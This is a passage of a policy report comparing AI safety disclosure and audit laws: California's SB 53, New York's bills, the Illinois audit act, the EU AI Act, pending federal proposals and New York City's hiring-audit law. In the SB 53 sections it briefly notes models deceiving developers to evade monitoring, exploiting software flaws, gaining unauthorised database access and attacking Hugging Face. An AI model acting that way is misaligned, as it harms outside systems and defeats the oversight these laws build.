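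The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation drew the opposite conclusion in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that without strong third-party verification, California risks enforcing the law only against fairly egregious violations. That seems right for violations that leave no public trace. An attorney general can see whether a company has published a framework, but not whether it skipped a test it promised there.

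New York's audit duty is harder to trace. In July 2025 the California committee credited the RAISE Act with requiring independent audits, and called this arguably the biggest difference between the two bills. But it cited an earlier draft than the one New York's legislature had passed, so the duty had probably been removed before the bill reached Governor Kathy Hochul. Axios's *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that she had then replaced the bill's text with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53. Her stated reason was that the original imposed broad obligations without being specific enough. The bill's sponsors celebrated a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026.

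Less than two months later, its Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, introduced a bill to add yearly verification. Under the May text of the bill (New York State Senate, 2026), a developer would hire a verifier and show it the unredacted versions of its published documents, everything it had filed with the state, and any other material "reasonably necessary" for the verification. The verifier would check whether the developer had followed its framework, whether its redactions were proper, and whether its public statements matched the findings. It would publish a summary, and the state could read the full report. The developer could choose its own verifier until 2029, after which it would have to choose a state-accredited one. The New York State Assembly (2026) received a matching bill in July.

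The proposal would close much of the gap that SB 53 leaves, but a verifier would check only whether the developer kept its promises, not whether the promises were good enough. The state office would decide later how much access a verifier must have, so the text does not settle whether "reasonably necessary" material includes the model itself. Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law that requires audits.

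### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but there is little official evidence of how well it works. This is partly because the law keeps incident reports confidential and does not require the first combined, anonymised accounts of incidents and employee complaints until January 2027.

The fullest outside assessment of the law is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It calls the law a critical first step that will produce evidence for later policy. It still treats some basic questions as open, including how detailed a framework should be, which companies the law should cover, and how officials should sort through incident reports. It concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The policy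 researchers who contributed know the subject well, but not all are detached from it, as some have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports.

SB 53 gives government bodies few means to verify what companies claim, although Singer and colleagues also write that the approach empowers them to do so. The state office must review incident reports, but the act does not let it test a model, interview staff or demand the assessment behind a summary.

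The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. The July draft covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights, but the final act covers it only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under SB 53 until someone was hurt. Loss of control over a model is also reportable only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the developer must report it only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and, in the developer's own judgement, shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

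These limits already matter because, as Singer and colleagues note, models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. An intrusion that injured nobody, caused less than $1 billion in damage and involved no deception of the developer would apparently not count as a critical safety incident. The act encourages developers to go beyond its requirements in some of what they publish, but it does not require them to report near misses.

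The best-known allegation of a breach came from a close reading of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable at hacking. The group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to OpenAI's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods.

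Disclosure worked in one respect, because the published framework gave the Midas Project something to accuse OpenAI of breaking. But the dispute depended on a sentence that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. The Midas Project could not examine the model or the safety records, and it had no right to sue the company.

### Scoring what companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers of large models disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities launched it in 2023 with 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; the model itself, including its capabilities and risks; and what happens after release, such as how people use the model. A developer gets one point for each indicator its disclosures satisfy.

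Ten developers averaged 37 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. In 2024, 14 developers averaged 58, after the researchers asked companies to submit reports and many disclosed information they had not published before. In 2025, the average for 13 developers was 41. The researchers had made the indicators more demanding and the group of companies had changed, so the drop does not prove that companies became that much more secretive. Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney to 95 for IBM.

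The index is useful for finding omissions. If most developers publish nothing about their training data, a legislator can see where a disclosure law would add information. The index can also show whether companies respond to public comparison, as they seem to have done in 2024.

But the researchers score only what a company publishes, so a high score does not mean that its disclosures are accurate or its models safe. A developer can earn a point for publishing the result of an easy safety test, while one that runs excellent tests but publishes none of them earns no points for them.

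### What disclosure can do on its own

John Bailey is aware of these gaps, but his American Enterprise Institute report, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), still calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

SB 53 also lets the state punish developers for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers for misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. It therefore deters lying better than carelessness, since a developer that sincerely relied on a weak test may have a defence.

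Published thresholds can also help outside testers. The committee argued in July 2025 that experts could test a model against the developer's own thresholds and see whether they got the same result as the developer. This works when the developer has described its test in enough detail for others to repeat it. It works less well for the most dangerous abilities, because the public version of a model usually refuses to help with weapons, while the developer may have tested a version without those refusals.

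Anthropic told the legislature that without a transparency law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It had an interest in making this argument, since it already published most of what the bill required and its competitors would now have to do the same. The argument may still be correct, because a company that publishes its failed safety tests while others stay silent can lose customers, and requiring every company to publish reduces that risk.

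Employees are probably the most important readers, because they can compare a published claim with what they saw at work. Someone who helped run a safety test knows if the report left out a bad result. If staff who assess or manage the gravest risks tell the attorney general about a violation or a serious danger, SB 53 forbids the developer to punish them. If such an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Other employees who report violations can rely on California's general whistleblower law.

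Outside evaluators do not get the same protection. The July draft barred developers from using contracts to stop outside firms from reporting dangers or violations to the attorney general. The legislature later removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower provisions, and the committee noted that this left red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) and auditors unprotected. An evaluator whose test results don't match the developer's published report therefore has no protection under SB 53 for telling the state.

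## Which laws give an outside examiner a right to enter?

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require large AI developers to open their records to an outside auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* otherwise repeats most of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) identifies the audit provisions as the main difference. The European Union gave the right of entry to a regulator, the European Commission, which can bring in outside experts. Several American proposals would go further, and two would station examiners inside the companies.

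### Who the Illinois auditor is

From January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire a third party to audit it each year. Illinois defines "large" as California does, and a company that becomes large later has 90 days before the duty begins. California's abandoned audit clause would have started in 2030, so the market for auditors has two years less to grow under the Illinois law.

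The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on what the auditor finds, so the auditor cannot own shares in the developer or receive a bonus for a clean report. The act does not expressly stop the developer from replacing a critical auditor the following year or buying other services from the same firm. A large consulting contract might count as a "financial interest", which the act does not define.

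Auditors need "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. They must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase comes from financial auditing, where the standards cover how to plan the work, gather evidence and document it. They don't cover how to judge the quality of a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons. No Illinois official is responsible for writing a standard for that or for approving auditors.

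### What the auditor can see

The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The only materials the act specifically requires are the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under it.

Even so, the auditor could answer questions that a reader of the published documents cannot. If a developer reports only that its model scored below the threshold for biological weapons and that an outside firm took part, the auditor could ask for the test records and the contract with that firm to learn which version of the model the firm tested, for how long, and whether the firm could disagree in public.

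It is less clear whether "materials" includes the model itself or interviews with staff. There is a good argument for interviews, because the audit report must assess in detail the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety, and an auditor can't judge that from an organisation chart. The argument for running the model is weaker, because records can usually show that a test took place. An auditor who suspects that the test was too easy or that someone altered the records would want to repeat it, but the act gives her no express right to do so. The Illinois audit therefore mainly provides contextual access and does not guarantee even the black-box access that an ordinary customer has.

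To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may make the auditor work on its premises, forbid her to copy or remove anything, restrict her note-taking and bind her to confidentiality. Some of these restrictions are sensible, because the files may describe how to bypass a model's safeguards, and a foreign government might find a small audit firm easier to hack than the developer. Casper and colleagues also suggested secure rooms on site.

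Limits on notes are harder to defend. Financial auditors must keep working papers that would let another experienced auditor follow how they reached their conclusions, and someone who has read thousands of pages without taking notes cannot produce such papers. The legislature evidently expected auditors to keep some papers, since the act exempts their "work papers" and "notes" from public records requests if the state comes to hold them. But the act does not specify how much note-taking a developer must allow.

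The act also has no procedure for settling disputes over access. Its list of punishable violations includes failing to have an independent audit "as required", so the attorney general could argue that an audit done without enough records does not count. The auditor can put pressure on the developer through her report, which must describe her methods and the nature of the information she reviewed. If the developer refused to show her the test records, she could say so in the report.

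### What the audit tests

The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the act. Besides the frontier AI framework, that section requires a report on each new model and regular summaries of risks from internal use. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and allows only necessary redactions. An auditor with the full documents can check whether a redacted paragraph contained a trade secret or just an embarrassing result.

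The audit does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which fall under other sections. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to safety incidents, so the auditor can check whether staff followed that process. But she does not have to check whether the developer reported an incident to the state within the 72 hours Illinois allows.

The Illinois auditor also doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe. As in California, a developer's framework doesn't have to meet any minimum standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that under SB 53 a company could, in effect, declare that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The Illinois wording leaves the same gap. A developer can set its threshold for biological weapons so high that no model will ever reach it, run the tests it promised,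 and receive a clean audit every year.

Vague promises cause a similar problem. California's abandoned clause would have required the auditor to judge whether those promises were clear enough to audit, but the Illinois act does not. The auditor can still recommend improvements if she finds a material deviation from the rules.

### What the public and the state learn

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. California's abandoned clause offered only anonymised, combined findings. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must list the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain any material deviation from the rules.

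However, the developer does the redacting, on much the same grounds as in California. Suppose the auditor finds that the developer tested an older version of its model than the one it released. The developer could plausibly remove the name of the test, the score and the difference between the versions. The public might then learn only that testing before release had one material deviation.

A separate clause lets the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency request the report, but they too get it "with redactions", so it is hard to see what the clause adds. The act also exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests. The drafters therefore seem to have expected officials to get the full text sometimes, but the act gives officials no express right to it. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model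 and for five years afterward, and the attorney general could presumably obtain that copy in a lawsuit.

A bad report has no automatic consequence. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The developer does not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations or delay a model. But every year an auditor who has seen the company's records must state in writing whether it kept its promises, which California does not require. The attorney general therefore no longer depends on a leak or a close reader to raise a suspicion.

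An auditor who thinks the published version misleads people has little protection for reporting it. The act's whistleblower clauses protect certain employees of the developer but not contractors, and her confidentiality agreement may forbid her to contact the state.

### The objection to separate state laws

Companies complain more about having to follow many different state laws than about any single audit clause. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, an analysis by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) for the law firm Skadden, calls the act part of an "emerging patchwork". Governor JB Pritzker blamed Washington, telling reporters at the signing that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests", according to the Daily Herald. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said in a statement from the Illinois Senate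 Democrats that safeguards should be in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the three states' laws have nearly identical definitions and enforcement, and reports that OpenAI endorsed the shared framework as the basis for a national standard. A developer that already complies with the other two states' laws would have to do little extra for Illinois apart from the audit.

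The act also lets developers avoid duplicate rules by complying instead with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated as equivalent. The federal rules must require independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois and that cover both the company's assessment of catastrophic risks and its incident reporting. The Illinois audit does not examine incident reports.

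### Europe's route through the regulator

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, but no private auditor, a right to enter a developer of general-purpose models. The Commission acts through its AI Office and can proceed in steps.

1. **Dialogue.** The AI Office may first hold what the act calls a structured dialogue with the provider, for instance about its internal tests and safeguards.
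2. **Documents.** Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that providers must keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline.
3. **The model.** Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It may do so if the documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk from the most capable models that could affect the whole European market or society.

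To evaluate a model, the Commission may ask for access through a query interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This is broader than Illinois's "materials" because it plainly includes the working model. Its scope is still open to dispute, because source code is only the program that trains or runs a model, and Article 92 does not name the weights, the training data or the logs. "Technical means" probably allows an evaluator to inspect the weights on the provider's servers. Training data and logs fit more naturally under the power to demand information.

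The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, including members of a scientific panel that advises it. The experts must be independent of every AI provider. The panel can also prompt an evaluation by sending the Commission a formal alert about a systemic risk. A business that builds products on a model can file a complaint against the model's provider, so the bank from the earlier examples could complain about the company that supplies its chatbot's language model. A researcher or newspaper can send the Commission evidence, but Article 92 gives them no right to make the Commission act.

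The enforcement powers behind the examination are much stronger than in Illinois. A provider can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover just for refusing access. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the sale of a model or order the provider to withdraw the model.

These powers have applied only since August 2026, too recently to judge how the Commission will use them. The public may not find out quickly, because Article 92 does not require the Commission to announce an evaluation or publish the result, and confidentiality rules bind its officials and experts. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply with their duties.

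Illinois requires every large developer to undergo an annual audit by an auditor the developer picks. European law doesn't guarantee an audit, but it lets the Commission conduct one, pick the examiner, test the model and act on the result.

### External evaluation under the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, brings in outsiders more routinely. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that refuse, as Meta did when the code came out, must show compliance by other means.

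Signatories with the most capable models commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test those models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The code also calls for giving evaluators adequate time and access. Depending on the risk, access may include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. This would let evaluators avoid the refusals that hamper outsiders who test the public version.

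A company can skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process. This avoids repeating work for a minor update, but the company makes the comparison first. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

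The second exception is understandable while there are few competent evaluators. But it weakens the commitment most for the gravest risks, such as biological weapons, because experts on those risks are the rarest. A company that offers poor pay or a tight deadline could fail to find an evaluator without refusing one. The Commission would therefore have to examine the terms the company offered as well as how long it searched.

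Signatories also commit to giving a suitable number of external evaluators free access for continued testing once a model is on the market. They publish the criteria for applicants, which gives academics a way to apply for access that Illinois does not provide, though the company still decides who meets the criteria.

### The bank's loan model in Europe

None of these powers would help an outsider examine the bank's loan-scoring model, which is not a general-purpose model. The AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and sets separate rules for them. The provider, not an outside body, normally assesses whether such a system complies.

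A national authority, which for banks is usually the financial supervisor, can then check the system. It is entitled to the documentation and to the data the provider used for training, validation and testing, and it can ask for the logs. It can demand source code only if it has exhausted the checks it can make with data and documents and still needs the code to assess compliance. This order works well when the authority suspects a gap in approval rates between two districts, because past cases are more useful than code for investigating it.

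These high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to December 2027 for systems like this one. Until then, a rejected applicant who suspects the bank's model has to rely on older anti-discrimination laws and data protection rules.

### What the pending proposals would add

Lawmakers in New York, California and Washington have proposed stronger rights of entry. The proposals differ mainly in who does the examining and what officials could do next.

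| Proposal | Who would examine | Power behind the examination |
|---|---|---|
| New York verifier bill | A private verifier hired by the developer, state-accredited from 2029 | The state could read the full report |
| FRONTIER Act (Congress) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Congress) | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
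| SAFE AI Act (Congress, discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Binding standards; the Commerce Secretary could block a release |
| ASSURE Act (California) | Evaluators assigned by the state, inside the company | Emergency orders to suspend training, use or release |

New York's bill is the closest to the Illinois act, and its verifier would likewise check whether developers keep their promises rather than whether their systems are safe. The bill would fix two of the Illinois act's weaknesses, because the state could read the whole report and would eventually decide who is qualified to write one.

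Each of the three federal proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Two of them rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses or recognises to assess AI developers. Two Republican congressmen proposed the original FRONTIER Act in July, which included independent audits and different duties for developers of different sizes (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It aimed partly to replace the patchwork of state rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill, and the new version would leave stronger state laws in place. OpenAI backed the bill's third-party reviews in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits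 of AI models*).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would give the examiner more leverage by making approval a condition of release. Under such a licensing system, a developer that obstructs the examination risks being unable to sell its model, without anyone having to win a lawsuit first, whereas in Illinois it risks a fine it can easily afford. But an examiner's mistakes could also do more harm under licensing, because a slow or incompetent examiner could hold up a harmless product.

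The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before any internal or external deployment. Testing before internal deployment matters because a developer can use a new model for its own coding and research long before releasing it to customers. An auditor who visits once a year could miss that period. Government evaluators also wouldn't depend on the company for their next contract, but the agency would have to recruit people whom the companies can pay far more.

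Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three proposals but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt development would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after enactment. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not begin until mid-2028, several months after the audit duty in Illinois. The draft has one Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy.

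California's ASSURE Act, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would combine embedded evaluators with state power. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) presents the bill as a fix for SB 53, arguing that nobody can tell whether incidents from the past year, including an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, met that law's reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows about such incidents therefore comes from companies that chose to report them.

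The state would assign evaluators to every developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, so developers would no longer choose their own. The spending threshold would cover well-funded laboratories with almost no revenue, which SB 53 and the Illinois act exempt from their main duties. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally and before releasing it, and report critical incidents within 24 hours.

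The bill would also let California's emergency services office order a company to disclose information about an incident. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the office could suspend a model's training, use or release, so an evaluator's warning could lead to action within days. Newsweek also describes a companion bill, SB 27, that would require developers to report independently verified figures each month on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers. An outsider could use those figures to check a company's claim that it takes safety seriously, which is hard to do from a published framework. California's attorney general sponsors both bills.

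Support for compulsory audits has grown partly because companies now accept outsiders voluntarily. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of December. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes the accord as non-binding. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups had already argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked Congress for mandatory, independent audits and for safety standards set by the government. An audit against the company's own framework, as in Illinois, would meet the request for audits but not the one for government standards.

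Federal bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. New York's legislative session also ends at the end of 2026. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress passed it in that form during 2027, the act could suspend the Illinois audits before the first one began.

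## What happened when New York City required bias audits of hiring tools?

New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, while the first compulsory audits in Illinois are still more than a year away. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the city was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Few employers published an audit, and the published audits often revealed little about the tools. For two years, the city hardly checked them.

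### What Local Law 144 requires

The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. It covers "automated employment decision tools", programs that use statistics or machine learning to score, classify or make recommendations about candidates for a job or promotion. For example, a program might score every CV out of 100 and pass the highest-scoring ones to a recruiter.

An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the result, and posts a summary of the findings on its website. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool and what characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must come ten business days ahead, according to *Pramana* (2026), a paper on verifying the claims of AI agents. Applicants can ask for a different assessment, but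 the employer does not have to offer one unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it.

Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a year-long violation could cost at most $547,500. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant.

The law places the duties on employers, although most of them rent their tools from a vendor. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate employers in its territory but not software companies based elsewhere.

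### How the rules narrowed the law

The law itself covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", in the wording that *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reproduces. Almost any scoring program could fit that description. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, then wrote rules to define it. Under the final version of April 2023, a tool counts only if the employer does one of three things with its output:

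- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other single criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion from other factors, including a person's judgement

Two employers might rent the same CV scorer and use it differently. One interviews the 50 applicants with the highest scores, while the other gives the score a weight of 30% and a recruiter's opinion 40%. Only the first needs an audit, even though a low score could cause both companies to reject the same applicant.

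Industry lobbying helped shape this definition, according to Lara Groves and colleagues' research on the public comments, summarised in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). Lobbying also helped limit the audits to race and sex, leaving out age, disability and pregnancy.

### The required calculation

The audit must report impact ratios, the measure used earlier to compare the bank's two districts. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool selects 40 of the men and 30 of the women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Auditors also calculate ratios for each racial and ethnic group and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

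American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no passing score. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.2 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although it may be liable under other discrimination laws.

The impact ratio doesn't measure whether the rejected women could have done the job, or whether the tool is good at finding people who can. It also doesn't show whether the gap could be due to chance. Federal guidance asks for statistical significance as well as a ratio below 0.8, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). In practice, the gap must be at least 1.96 times its standard error. With 100 applicants of each sex, the formula from the bank example gives a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points, so the 10-point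 gap is only 1.5 standard errors and could well be due to chance. With 200 of each and the same selection rates, the impact ratio would still be 0.75, but the gap would be 2.1 standard errors and would meet the threshold.

For tools that only give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. But employers rarely set their cut-off at the median. If 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above it, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 and 18 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is one-ninth of a man's, and the required figures would not show it. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues raised this kind of objection in *Local Law 144* (2023), before enforcement began. They worked for Holistic AI, a firm that later carried out many of the audits.

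### Why a missing report proves nothing

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as a job applicant would. The students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

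The researchers found no audit report for about 95% of employers, but outsiders can't tell how many of those employers were breaking the law. The researchers called this problem "null compliance." An employer with no visible report might not use a hiring tool, or it might use one but have decided that its recruiters' opinions count for more than the tool's output. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have posted its report on an obscure page. It might also have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. When the researchers emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

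The sample for this count came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is not a good guide to warehouses or restaurants. The students also could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

Some evidence suggests that employers hid bad results. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. The auditors also thought that many, if not most, of the tools on the market had ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that the Cornell students found were that low. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the search began and did not answer the researchers' questions about why.

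The auditors' estimate is an impression, and the tools they see may not be typical. But employers do have a reason to hide low ratios. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. An employer that publishes nothing risks a city fine, but fines turned out to be very unlikely, so its lawyers could reasonably advise it to break the disclosure law.

### What the published reports left out

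Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), collected every report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Although the law requires an audit every year, the team could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had posted the new report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier figures.

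Some employers did publish unflattering numbers. Just over half of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. This is consistent with the earlier study's nine low ratios out of 386, because a single audit can contain a dozen or more ratios.

The numbers were often based on poor data. About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used invented test data, and the rest did not make clear which they used. The rules allow test data when there are too few real records for a statistically meaningful result. One report used applicant scores from a random-number generator. With enough applicants, random scores will give every group a ratio close to 1 regardless of the tool, so that audit did not test the tool for bias.

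Many applicants also decline to state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. This affected 83% of the audits, and in several the missing applicants far outnumbered the rest. Suppose 50 people of unknown sex also applied, in addition to the 100 men and 100 women above. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 30 out of 150, or 20%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. If the tool instead selected all 50 women, the ratio would rise to 1.33. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave enough information and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share was 28%.

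The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

The audits also left out basic facts. In 62% of them, the team could not tell what job the tool was screening for. Without a version number, readers can't tell whether a ratio improved from one year to the next because the vendor fixed the tool or because the auditor used different data. Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. More than half of the audits had a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most-selected group, as the rules require.

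Companies still made large claims. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of "any biases". One auditor graded tools as having "passed", and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool.

### What the auditors could see

Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor but gives that auditor no right of access. Cen and Alur point out that the rules leave it to the auditor, or to a future standard, to determine how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also leave open whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring process around it.

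The published reports usually don't state what access the auditor had. The best evidence on access comes from interviews by Groves and colleagues, in which auditors described serious difficulty getting the data they needed. The auditors also worried that the loose rules would let companies pick favourable data.

Some of this difficulty arises because the law regulates the employer instead of the vendor. Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors normally cannot access the vendor's training data or the inner workings of its software. Even an employer that shares all its files may therefore be unable to show the auditor the model.

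The law requires a calculation that needs only each applicant's race, sex and result from the tool. An auditor can therefore satisfy the law with a spreadsheet that someone else prepared, without running the tool.

The spreadsheet may not even describe the employer that publishes the audit. The rules let an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and from different kinds of jobs. Sarah Bana, one of the authors of *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, described the danger to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*: a tool could favour a group for warehouse jobs and reject it for finance jobs, and the average would look balanced. With invented numbers, it works like this:

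| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and some of the results were identical, possibly because the audits pooled data from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues think the reports probably drew on the same analyses. A JetBlue applicant who read the company's audit could not tell how many of the people it covered had applied to JetBlue.

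Pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games, gave Bana and her colleagues records of 4 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. This let them measure differences between positions that pooled data hides. The pooled results looked acceptable, since the tools recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was both below 0.8 and statistically significant. Black applicants sent about a quarter of their applications to those positions.

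The records date from 2018 to 2022, before the city began enforcing the law, and most applicants had not stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect the true number of affected positions to be higher, because they had to leave out jobs where too few applicants had stated their race. They also say the city's guidance does not address the difference between pooled and job-by-job ratios, so an auditor can follow it and still miss the problem.

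In an earlier study that pymetrics paid for, outside researchers inspected seven of the company's models and confirmed that it built them to avoid discriminatory results during training. Both findings can be true, because a model that treats groups equally on its training data may not do so with actual applicants. The records of real decisions revealed more here than the design of the models did, much as past loan applications would at the bank in the earlier examples.

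Pymetrics could not edit or veto the later study, though the researchers had to keep some company information confidential. They got access through a private agreement that ended in December 2025, not through Local Law 144, and a vendor could have refused such a request without breaking any rule.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller's office called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

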